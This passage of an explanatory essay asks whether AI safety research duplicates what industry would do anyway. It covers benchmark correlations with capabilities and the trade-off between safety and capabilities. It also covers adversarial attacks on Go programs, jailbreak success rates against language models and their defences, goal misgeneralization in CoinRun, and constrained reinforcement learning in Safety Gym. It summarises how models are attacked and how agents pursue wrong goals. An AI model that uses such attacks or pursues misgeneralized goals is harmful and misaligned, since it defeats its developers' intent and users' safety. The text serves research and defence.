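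For n models without ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. On truthfulness, only C and D are out of order, by one place each, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 90%. On attack resistance, Σd² is 18 and the correlation is 10%.

Ren and colleagues counted any correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, they noted that scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests, have a correlation of 81.5%. Among chat models, their capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A safety benchmark that has a 75% correlation with general capabilities therefore tracks them about as closely as one capability benchmark tracks another.

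### Results

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks closely followed general capabilities. The table gives the main results for chat models and two for image classifiers. It uses the combined capabilities score as the measure of capabilities, except in the calibration rows, which use accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the image rows, which use ordinary accuracy on ImageNet.

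| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference | MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Human preference | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| Calibration | Brier score | 95.5% | – |
| Calibration | RMS calibration error | 20.1% | – |
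| Robustness, altered or difficult text | ANLI | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| Robustness, altered or difficult text | AdvGLUE | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| Robustness, altered or difficult text | AdvGLUE++ | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Robustness, jailbreaks | Human-written prompts | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Robustness, jailbreaks | TAP | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| Robustness, jailbreaks | GCG | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| Robustness, images | ImageNet-A | 97.9% | – |
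| Robustness, images | PGD attack | −41.8% | – |
| Ethics, knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Ethics, behaviour | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Ethics, behaviour | Sycophancy | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Misuse | WMDP, biology | −87.5% | −91.1% |
| Misuse | WMDP, chemistry | −81.1% | −83.0% |
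| Misuse | WMDP, cybersecurity | −86.0% | −85.7% |

Some robustness benchmarks measure something distinct from general capabilities, and others don't. ANLI consists of language questions that people wrote to fool the leading models of its time, and ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that classifiers often mislabel. More capable models get more of both right. AdvGLUE adds typos, paraphrases and similar changes to an older set of language tasks, but scores on the original tasks already had a 61.7% correlation with capabilities, so the changes barely affected what the test measured.

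More capable models, however, were no better, or somewhat worse, at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it has learned to refuse. In tests of instruction following, the correlation with capabilities was also weaker when users tried to make the model misbehave. It was 57.8% on IFEval, which checks simple instructions such as word limits. On the RuLES benchmark, it fell from 41.6% on basic rules to 16.1% when a user tried to talk the model into breaking them.

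The negative result for images probably has a different cause. The PGD attack makes tiny adjustments to an image until a classifier misclassifies it. Ren and colleagues tested it on classifiers that had been trained, at many different strengths, to resist such attacks. Stronger training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, so the −41.8% may reflect the training settings people chose more than any general effect of capability.

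Calibration shows how much can depend on the choice of metric. The Brier score, which averages the squared error of a model's stated probabilities, can be split into two parts:

expected squared calibration error + E[p(1 − p)]

Here p is how often the model is right when it states a given level of confidence. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first part is zero for each. The second part is 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second. Lower is better, so the more accurate model gets a better score on a test of calibration. RMS calibration error is the square root of the first part alone, and it was only weakly related to accuracy. By this measure, chat models were on average 11.5% worse calibrated than base models.

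TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Ren and colleagues found that the multiple-choice version measures little beyond ordinary accuracy. When chat models wrote their own answers, the correlation between their scores and general capabilities was 72.9% if an answer had to be both true and informative, but 32.8% if it only had to be true, a standard that "I have no comment" meets. Whether the benchmark counts as a capabilities test or a distinct safety test therefore depends on whether evasive answers earn credit.

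WMDP, the misuse benchmark, tests knowledge that would help someone build weapons or attack computers. Ren and colleagues reversed the scale so that models with less of this knowledge score higher. The reversed score correlates with general capability about as strongly as QuALITY scores do, but negatively. They classed the benchmark as safe from safetywashing because making a model bigger doesn't improve its score.

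They also gave an example of safetywashing from industry. BBQ, a bias benchmark, includes questions with clear answers to contrast with its ambiguous ones. Scores on the clear questions have a 76.8% correlation with capabilities. BBQ's creators did not intend these questions as a measure of bias, but Google DeepMind reported results on them as a safety metric for its Gemma models.

### From correlations to judgements about research

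Based on these results, Ren and colleagues argued that if a safety property improves as companies add compute, safety researchers should turn to problems that will remain or grow worse. The results also bear on whether industry would have made the same progress anyway, since a company that buys more compute for commercial reasons would also get better TruthfulQA scores, whether or not anyone was studying truthfulness.

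But a correlation across models does not show what any piece of research caused. Suppose someone finds a training method that adds 20 points to every model's truthfulness score in the invented table and changes nothing else. This is pure differential progress by Hendrycks and Mazeika's test, but the models stay in the same order, so the correlation is still 90%. Anyone who looked only at the correlation would conclude that truthfulness research was a poor choice, both before and after the discovery.

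The same problem affects the real figures. All 26 chat models had already been trained to follow instructions, and some of the methods for this came from safety researchers. Once every company uses a method, it no longer explains differences between models, and the remaining differences may correlate with compute. Ren and colleagues allowed for this, writing that a widely adopted robustness technique could tie robustness to capabilities, after which researchers could move on to other problems. A high correlation in 2024 could therefore mean that a problem was never distinct from capabilities, or that safety researchers had found a solution and industry had adopted it.

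A high correlation can also arise because the benchmark score doesn't measure what the safety research is trying to improve. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions that its creators hoped were difficult enough for realistic oversight experiments. Such an experiment might test how much an oversight method helps a person who can't answer the questions get reliable answers from a model that can. A model's own GPQA score measures only how well it knows science, so its correlation with capabilities is expected and reveals little about the oversight method. Ren and colleagues fairly complained that existing evaluations did not separate safety from capabilities, but this supports building better evaluations at least as much as it supports leaving the field.

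They made a similar concession about alignment, writing that if models still fail in rare, dangerous cases as they become more capable, current benchmarks do not meaningfully capture those failures. MT-Bench, for example, has 80 conversations of the kind an ordinary user might hold. A model could do very well on it and still pursue the wrong goal in an unfamiliar situation. Yet they concluded that whole subfields, including alignment and scalable oversight, are highly correlated with capabilities, although they had tested only a few benchmarks from each.

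Even when a benchmark is sound, improvement with scale may not make a system reliable enough. Hendrycks and Mazeika measured reliability in "nines", with k = −log₁₀(1 − p) for a success rate of p, so 99% is two nines and 99.99% is four. Each additional nine cuts the chance of failure tenfold. They argued that no number of nines is enough for existential risks, a stricter standard than the 99.99994% in Critch's calculation. A rise from 80% to 95% on a benchmark is only a rise from 0.7 to 1.3 nines. If improvement with scale slows after that, much work remains even though the property correlates strongly with capabilities.

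Ren and colleagues warned that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good. A benchmark that gave random scores would also have a correlation near zero. With 26 unrelated models, chance alone would produce a correlation beyond ±39% about one time in twenty, and eight of these models were related, as members of the Qwen-1.5 family. The data therefore cannot clearly separate 33.2% for Discrim-Eval from 45.8% for AdvGLUE++, although the two lie on opposite sides of the 40% line. The difference between jailbreaks and ANLI is much too large for this uncertainty to matter.

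A low correlation is also not evidence that industry will neglect a problem. More compute did not make chat models resist jailbreaks, but a company whose chatbot gives out dangerous instructions has obvious reasons to pay for other ways to prevent jailbreaks. The correlation measures whether a property improves with scale, but whether industry would have done the work anyway also depends on what companies will pay for separately.

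The study bears most directly on two of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", distribution shift and scalable oversight. It did not test safe exploration, and it left out anomaly detection because that area lacked a well-established benchmark. It used openly available models no newer than the Llama 3 generation of 2024, and such results can change. Ren and colleagues pointed out that ANLI may have measured something distinct in earlier models before it became almost a test of general performance. They recommended that developers recheck the correlations whenever new training techniques are adopted.

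### Whether to avoid safety work that improves capabilities

Even a perfect measurement would not settle how much progress in capabilities a researcher should accept in exchange for safety. Two researchers debated this on a forum after ChatGPT's release. One had done early work on learning from human feedback, and the other defended the rule that safety research should advance capabilities as little as possible.

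The human-feedback researcher agreed that making AI smarter does not in itself make it safer. The goal, on this view, is for systems to be safer by the time they reach a given level of capability, and reaching that level sooner doesn't help. But refusing to do any safety work that improves capabilities, with robustness and RLHF as the main examples, would give up realistic approaches to safety for small delays.

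The defender of the rule replied that the choice was rarely so stark, because most research on adversarial robustness, transparency and anomaly detection had not made models generally more capable. The defender agreed that research should ultimately be judged by its balance of safety and capabilities, but did not want researchers to estimate that balance case by case. Researchers face competitive pressure and tend to reason in favour of what they already want to do, so a simple rule would protect them from their own optimism. The defender's example was InstructGPT, OpenAI's first large application of RLHF to a language model. The defender believed that this work by an alignment team had made ChatGPT arrive sooner and drawn billions of dollars into the race to build advanced AI.

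Part of the dispute was over the meaning of "capabilities". The human-feedback researcher argued that unreliability keeps AI out of many applications, so any robustness method that works in practice will make products more valuable. The defender judged general capabilities by measures such as ImageNet accuracy, not by commercial value. If robustness research ever became the best way to raise that accuracy, the defender expected many capabilities researchers to take it up and thought safety researchers should then move on. Much robustness research has no capabilities externality under this narrower definition, but successful robustness research almost always has one under the broader definition, which is closer to what Critch had in mind when he wrote about faster deployment.

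The human-feedback researcher also gave a numerical objection to the rule. Suppose that, for the same effort, one project yields 1 unit of safety and no capabilities, and another yields 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities. A rule of minimal externalities favours the project that yields less safety, and so does a literal safety-capabilities ratio, since any amount of safety divided by zero capabilities is unbeatable. The researcher preferred to subtract a cost:

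value = safety progress − X × acceleration

If one unit of acceleration does X units of harm, the larger project is worth 10 − X and the smaller one is worth 1. The larger project is better if X is below 9.

Like the comparison in the illustrative model earlier, this one requires an estimate of how much safety work speeds up AI progress. The human-feedback researcher guessed that if a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Adding the same number of people to capabilities research might speed it up by only 3%, because the field is crowded and depends heavily on compute. If dangerous AI were ten years away, a 1% speedup would bring it about five weeks closer. At the invented rate used earlier, 0.005 percentage points of risk per day, those five weeks would add about 0.18 points of risk. The safety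 researchers would have to reduce risk by more than that to justify their work.

The researcher called these figures a rough argument made without looking at particular cases. They are averages, which can hide one project with an unusually large effect, and the defender thought InstructGPT was such a project. The human-feedback researcher attributed the excitement over ChatGPT mainly to OpenAI's decision to offer it free to the public, and pointed out that Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant earlier and used it for research without attracting much attention. The researcher did agree with the defender that safety researchers should not build bigger models sooner just to study their dangers, because they can do most of that work later, when such models exist anyway.

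## Robustness: average reliability, worst cases and wrong goals

Researchers use "robustness" for three properties, and the criticism fits some of them much better than others. A system may be called robust because it stays accurate when ordinary circumstances change, resists inputs an opponent has chosen to make it fail, or keeps pursuing the intended goal in new situations.

| Property | Where the difficult situations come from | Example of a failure |
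|---|---|---|
| Robustness to natural distribution shift | Ordinary variation in the world | A pneumonia detector is less accurate on X-rays from another hospital |
| Adversarial robustness | An opponent who searches for them | A superhuman Go program loses to an opponent that amateurs can beat |
| Goal robustness | Cases where the intended goal and a similar goal diverge | A game-playing agent runs past the coin it should collect |

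In 2016, Amodei and colleagues wrote mainly about natural distribution shift and left adversarial attacks aside. Nobody had yet demonstrated the coin failure in an experiment. Critch later gave out-of-distribution robustness a single score.

### Average-case and worst-case objectives

Let ℓ(f, x) be the loss of system f on input x, a number that is higher when the system does worse. Ordinary training tries to reduce the expected loss over a distribution D of inputs:

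average-case loss = E_{x∼D}[ℓ(f, x)]

A worst-case objective instead looks at the single most damaging input in a set S:

worst-case loss = max_{x∈S} ℓ(f, x)

Suppose a system fails on 100 of a million equally likely inputs, and each failure counts as a loss of 1. The average loss is 0.0001 and the worst-case loss is 1. If engineers fix 99 of the failures, the average loss falls by 99% but the worst-case loss is still 1, because an opponent can use the remaining failure. The fixes may still help by making the last failure harder to find, so researchers also measure how much effort an attack takes.

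A market may reward average reliability more than worst-case reliability because customers can judge the average by trying a product on their own work, while a one-in-a-million failure will probably not appear in a trial. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) argued that there are incentives to make systems partly robust, but not to prepare them for rare events outside past experience. They also thought competition would push companies to take shortcuts. Their example was the 737 MAX, which Boeing designed unsafely to keep pace with competitors. Two crashes of the aircraft killed 346 people.

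Some companies have good commercial reasons to care about the worst case. A firm that sells malware detection will lose customers if criminals can easily evade its product. So the incentive depends on who suffers from a failure and whether they can trace it to the product.

### Natural distribution shift

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Most robustness research at the time used artificial changes to photographs, such as added noise or simulated weather, and they tested whether methods that helped with these changes also helped with natural differences between sets of photographs. They found that the benefits often transferred little or not at all, and that most techniques gave no robustness to natural differences. The main exception was training on larger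 and more diverse datasets, which helped in several cases but was far from closing the gap in accuracy.

This finding favours the critics. Companies already wanted more and broader data to improve ordinary accuracy, so they had a commercial reason to do what worked best. Ren and colleagues later found that accuracy on difficult natural photographs rose almost in step with ordinary accuracy. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda Benjamin Plaut wrote at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives a similar example. Classifiers trained mostly on white faces did poorly on other faces, but the same kind of model trained on a racially balanced dataset did better overall and was more consistent across groups.

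The study by Taori and colleagues also weakens the charge of harm. If most specialized robustness techniques helped little with natural distribution shift, they probably did little to make products deployable sooner. But the study compared techniques rather than the people who developed them, so it cannot show how soon companies would have worked on the problem without safety researchers.

Scale and commercial effort have reduced errors under natural shift but not removed them. Plaut cites evidence from 2025 that language models of all sizes do worse under distribution shift in many settings. Rare cases are especially difficult. A stop sign may be tilted, partly hidden or printed on a shirt, and a driver should ignore one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues reported that models trained on petabytes of driving data still could not handle such cases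 reliably. Makers of self-driving cars had a strong reason to fix these failures, since a mistake can kill a passenger, so the failures persisted because the problem was hard rather than because industry had neglected it.

Companies have less incentive to prevent rare failures when the harm spreads beyond the company that caused them. In the 2010 Flash Crash, automated trading systems reacted to one another and temporarily wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market. The criticism that industry would have done this work anyway therefore applies best to robustness against everyday variation, and it weakens as failures become rarer and more of the harm falls on outsiders.

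### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Go is a clean test of whether strong average performance brings worst-case robustness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and searches possible continuations before each move. Search is measured in visits, and at 4,096 visits per move KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players.

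Wang and colleagues trained an opponent, or adversary, on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so it learned to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It could query KataGo's neural network about any position but had no access to the network's weights. The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules.

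Wang and colleagues blocked this trick and repeated the training. The second adversary found a "cyclic" attack: it lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. It won 1,007 of 1,052 games against the patched program at 4,096 visits, and 72% of games against the original program even at ten million visits. Yet amateurs could beat this adversary. Human experts could also learn its attack and use it themselves.

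Go should have been an easy case for robustness, because a player has only a limited set of legal moves and a program that trains against itself always faces an opponent playing to win. The cyclic attack also worked against other superhuman programs, including Tencent's FineArt, so neither superhuman strength nor development by a large company had removed the weakness.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo's developer had begun the first in December 2022, starting 0.08% of training games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions based on the cyclic attack. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat the program and the program learned to resist it. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which is good at detecting local patterns, with a vision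 transformer. They trained new adversaries against each defended program.

| Program attacked | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on attack positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo of May 2024, trained on further attack positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| Program after nine rounds, final adversary from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
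| Program after nine rounds, new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Program after nine rounds, the same new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help, in that the program that had been through nine rounds usually beat the earlier adversaries, and the new adversary almost always lost when the program searched more deeply. More search also helped the December 2023 version of KataGo. The new cyclic attack beat it in 65% of games at 4,096 visits but 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, an account by FAR.AI, the non-profit behind the Go research. But the programs had learned to resist particular versions of the attack without learning the general idea, which a human novice can easily pick up. The new adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits needed less than 5% as much compute as the program it was attacking.

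Other designs may do better. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network combining convolutional and transformer layers greatly reduced the success rate of a cyclic attack, which had averaged 70.44%. Tseng and colleagues described this hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable. They also thought it might be possible to defend a Go program fully by training it against enough different attacks, since defending against any fixed attack took little compute.

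The Go experiments are mixed evidence on whether industry would have done this work anyway. KataGo's developer responded to the attack after researchers published it, but devoted few training games to it. Tseng and colleagues used many more, explaining that they were more willing than the developer to give up some average strength. One would expect this difference if users mainly want a strong program. However, Timbers and colleagues were independently developing a similar attack at about the same time, and beat a copy of another leading program, AlphaZero, in 65% of games at 800 visits. Someone would therefore probably have found this kind of weakness soon even without the FAR.AI researchers, although that would not have guaranteed a fix.

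### Attacks on language models

Ren and colleagues found that scale alone did not make the chat models they tested better at resisting jailbreaks, so developers have to train for jailbreak resistance separately.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) shows that such training can make a model much harder to attack. Its method trains one language model to attack and another to defend itself. The researchers then used three established automated methods to search for prompts that would make the defending model comply with harmful requests. These attacks succeeded in 45.0%, 48.8% and 61.6% of cases against the original model, and in 7.2%, 10.0% and 25.3% after the training. Another defence did slightly better against the third attack, at 23.4%, but much worse against the other two.

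These figures show that a defence can be useful without being complete. An attacker who can choose the method will choose the one that succeeds most often, so the 25.3% matters more than the 7.2%. The figures come from research models, so they don't measure how often people can misuse a commercial service, which may have additional filters and monitoring.

The field's history is also a reason for caution about defences that look successful when published. *Position* (2025), a paper on machine-learning security, describes a cycle in which researchers design a defence against a known attack and others then find a way around it. It concludes that such defences offer at best limited resistance to a motivated attacker. The criticism is therefore partly right about adversarial robustness, because industry has reasons to pay for this work. But neither larger models nor known defences have reliably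 provided the worst-case protection that a dangerous system would need.

### Goal misgeneralization

The two kinds of robustness discussed so far concern systems that make mistakes at the task they were given. A system can also competently pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure. The paper defines goal misgeneralization as what happens when an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different objective from the one it was trained on.

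Their main example used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent jumps over obstacles and avoids enemies to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and an agent trained this way ends up collecting it about 95% of the time. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

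To find out what the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. If the agent had been trying to reach the wall, it should have stopped there. Instead, it kept moving right and passed through all 114 times it reached the wall. The part of the system that predicts future reward, however, gave its highest values at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its predictions.

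The reward function was correct throughout and the agent's behaviour scored badly on it, so this was not reward hacking. The agent failed because "get the coin" and "go right" had led to the same behaviour in training, and so had earned the same reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity and argues that many training strategies risk goal misgeneralization.

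A wrong goal may be more dangerous than incompetence, because an incompetent agent mostly causes accidents, while a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if an agent plans by predicting the consequences of its actions and scoring them, and the scoring is biased, better predictions may make the agent more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. In that case, progress that a company would welcome as better generalization could make the safety problem worse.

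In CoinRun, however, varying the coin's position during training was a simple remedy. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went after the coin much more often. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere in new levels. This again supports the critics, since companies have commercial reasons to train on varied data.

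But the designers of these experiments knew which two features to separate. In a more complex task, nobody may notice that two goals coincide until the system acts on the wrong one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) showed mathematically why ordinary training can miss this. In its example, a mouse in a maze should find cheese that is usually in the top-left corner.

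Suppose a mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99, while one that always reaches the cheese averages 1. If training stops when the average is within 0.02 of the best possible score, it may produce either mouse. If the cheese is outside the corner in 90% of the mazes the mouse later meets, the corner-seeking mouse averages only 0.10.

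Abdel Sadek and colleagues proposed looking at regret instead, which is how far a policy π falls short of the best policy in a particular maze θ:

regret(π, θ) = max_{π′} V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

V is the expected total reward. Minimax regret training searches for the policy whose worst-case regret across mazes is smallest. An opponent who chooses the mazes can move the cheese away from the corner, which gives the corner-seeking mouse a regret of 1, so a tolerance of 0.02 now excludes it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that ideal training of this kind avoids goal misgeneralization within the space of mazes it covers. In experiments, existing versions were more robust than ordinary training but still sometimes produced agents with the wrong goal.

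The proof assumes that designers can train on the situations that separate the two goals and that the reward is correct there. The second assumption fails if they overlooked what should happen in unusual cases. The method's history also makes it harder to judge whether industry would have done this work anyway. Earlier researchers had promoted this kind of training because it could make agents learn faster and stay capable in new environments. The study's contribution was to show that it also addresses wrong goals.

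### Detecting unfamiliar situations

Plaut's research agenda starts from the view that no training set can cover every situation an agent will meet. Suppose a robot learned to make coffee on uncluttered surfaces and now finds a vase in the way. Nothing in its training shows whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. Plaut therefore wants agents to recognize unfamiliar situations and act cautiously, for example by asking a person for help or doing nothing until help arrives.

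In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent playing CoinRun would do better if it could ask an expert for help. They trained the agent with the coin always at the end of the level, and the expert, a second agent, with coins in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels of the random version and could ask the expert which action to take. Asking for help improved its performance, but methods based on its uncertainty about its next action mostly made it ask when it had already reached the far wall. Asking when an observation looked unusual worked better, but only about as well as asking at random moments.

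This seemed to happen because the agent's internal representation of the scene did not include the coin. To test this, Trinh and colleagues trained two other systems on the random levels to decide when the agent should ask. The one given the screen asked 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when no coin was visible. The one given only the agent's internal representation asked 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without one. This second system had learned to ask near ledges, where there were often coins.

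In a follow-up experiment that Plaut describes, the expert kept control for the rest of the level once the agent had asked for help. The two best methods were simple. In one, the agent asked for help when it gave a low probability even to its preferred action, and in the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step. More sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar input did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask. Plaut suggested that a small coin in a new place is a subtler change than the changes these detectors usually have to find.

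Asking with a fixed probability works because an agent that has missed the coin stays in the level longer and so gets more chances to ask. Plaut acknowledged that this helps only because running to the wall is harmless in CoinRun. If the wrong goal led the agent to do something irreversible, asking afterwards would be useless.

This result is evidence that ordinary progress will not solve the problem as a by-product. Detecting unfamiliar input is already a popular research area with many practical uses, yet its tools failed at a task that anyone watching the screen could do. However, the result comes from only one video game, and better detectors might do as well as people.

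Plaut's work on language models suggests the opposite. He and his colleagues gave twelve models 144 tasks that required software tools, and added instructions to quit if the models could not rule out harm. On scales from 0 to 3, average safety scores rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. A company could add such instructions at almost no cost. Plaut cautioned that the improvement might come from reminding the models about safety rather than from the option to quit, and that his group had used only one benchmark.

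In one of Plaut's theoretical results, an agent that asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations eventually performs almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often, even if some mistakes are irreparable. The proof assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar a new situation is to earlier ones, which no real system can do. Plaut accepts that better generalization makes systems both safer and more capable, but argues that work on caution puts safety first, because a cautious agent gives up some useful actions to avoid harmful errors. He expects companies to face commercial pressure to deploy agents even where people cannot supervise them adequately.

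The criticism fits goal misgeneralization worst. A company can fix a wrong goal once it has caused a visible failure, and customers will pay for the fix. But if the wrong goal leads to the same behaviour as the intended one in all testing and commercial use, the company has no sign that anything is wrong. The main uncertainty is how often this happens outside games. Plaut knew of no demonstration in language models, although some researchers have conjectured that goal misgeneralization explains why InstructGPT competently answered questions about how to commit crimes. Critch's low score for out-of-distribution robustness is therefore easiest to defend for everyday natural shift and hardest to defend for wrong goals.

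## Safe exploration and side effects

A company that trains robots in its own factory pays for whatever they break while learning, so one would expect industry to fund research on safe exploration. The argument that industry would have done the work anyway is weaker for side effects, because a company can easily overlook harm that the objective doesn't penalize.

### Constrained reinforcement learning

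Researchers often treat safe exploration as a problem in constrained reinforcement learning. At each step t, the agent receives a reward rₜ for progress on its task and a separate cost cₜ if it does something unsafe. Training then looks for the policy π that solves

maximize E[Σ rₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d

Here E is the average over many runs of the policy, and d is a limit that the designers choose.

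OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explained the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Suppose each trip pays 10 (an invented number), and the car can drive carefully or fast.

| Driving style | Trips per day | Collisions per day | Daily earnings, fine of 100 | Daily earnings, fine of 210 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 20 | 0.01 | 199 | 197.90 |
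| Fast | 30 | 0.50 | 250 | 195 |

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designers set the fine for a collision before training. If they choose 100, the car learns to drive fast, because careful driving earns more only when the fine is above about 204. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designers set a limit on the collision rate, say 0.1 a day, and the training algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that limit. If fares doubled, the necessary fine would double too, but the designers would not have to change the limit.

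Lagrangian methods make this adjustment automatically. They solve

max over θ, min over λ ≥ 0, of f(θ) − λg(θ)

where θ stands for the numbers that define the policy, f is the expected reward and g is the expected cost minus the limit. The multiplier λ works like the fine. It rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls when the policy is within it.

Because the limit applies to an average, it can permit a lot of dangerous behaviour. A car that drove fast on 18% of days and carefully on the rest would still average fewer than 0.1 collisions a day. Ray, Achiam and Amodei mention stricter versions in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, such as a limit on the probability that total cost exceeds some threshold. Their experiments limited the average, which is closer to the everyday reliability customers pay for than to protection against the worst case.

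### Safety Gym

In November 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for testing constrained reinforcement learning. Dario Amodei, first author on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", helped create it. DeepMind's earlier gridworlds included only one environment specifically for safe exploration.

The simulated robots are Point, which moves on a flat plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot has to reach a goal, press the correct button or push a box to a target, while avoiding things such as danger zones, fragile vases and moving objects. The three robots, three tasks and two levels of clutter make 18 environments that record safety violations. The layout changes at the start of every run, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a route.

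An agent incurs a cost of 1 at each step where it does something unsafe. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the limit at an average cost of 25 per episode. They also counted every unsafe step during training, because a test of the finished agent would miss the crashes it had learned from. An agent that kept to the limit throughout training would have a cost rate of 0.025 per step. Point and Car trained for ten million steps, so even this standard allowed 250,000 unsafe steps.

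Ray and colleagues compared two ordinary algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with Lagrangian versions of both and with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which recalculates its penalty at every update. The table gives averages over the 18 environments, scaled so that ordinary PPO scores 1. "Violation" is how far the average cost at the end of training exceeded the limit.

| Algorithm | Reward | Violation | Cost rate over all of training |
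|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the limit, but earned at most a third of PPO's reward. CPO earned more but exceeded the limit in almost every environment, although it had outperformed Lagrangian methods in an earlier study. The Lagrangian methods earned almost no reward with the hardest robot, which had four legs, although ordinary algorithms taught it to walk. Ray and colleagues ran each algorithm only three times per environment and tuned the algorithms by hand, so better-tuned versions might do better.

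In these experiments, improving safety reduced task performance. That counts against the claim that such research improves capabilities in the narrow sense of benchmark scores, although the research could still help a company deploy robots sooner.

The algorithms also had to keep making mistakes to learn from them. Aray, a forum commenter who had worked on Safety Gym, joked that current methods learn not to run into a wall by running into it millions of times. Aray therefore expected that, for now, anything that helped agents learn from fewer trials would probably make exploration safer too. Companies have obvious reasons to want agents that learn from fewer trials.

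### Who used constrained methods afterwards

The mathematics of constrained reinforcement learning came from outside AI safety research. Ray and colleagues at OpenAI took it from Eitan Altman's 1999 work on constrained decision processes, and compared it to the way safety engineers already specify hazards that a machine must avoid. They contributed a common benchmark and an argument for adopting one formalism, and others could probably have supplied both fairly soon.

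The clearest later use is in academic robotics. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics*, from the University of Toronto, introduced a similar test suite called safe-control-gym, which also covers methods from control engineering. OpenAI's code is now archived, according to the *safety-gym* entry in SourcePulse, a software directory. None of these sources describes a carmaker or factory operator using constrained reinforcement learning in a product. Companies may use it without saying so, so it is unclear how widely it is used in driving and industrial control.

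Demand for safe exploration may have been weak because most training took place in simulators, where crashes do no damage. Ray and colleagues acknowledged this but expected developers to start training agents directly in the real world, since interactions with people are hard to simulate. If that shift came late or not at all, companies would have had little reason to fund safe exploration, however much they cared about the safety of the finished product.

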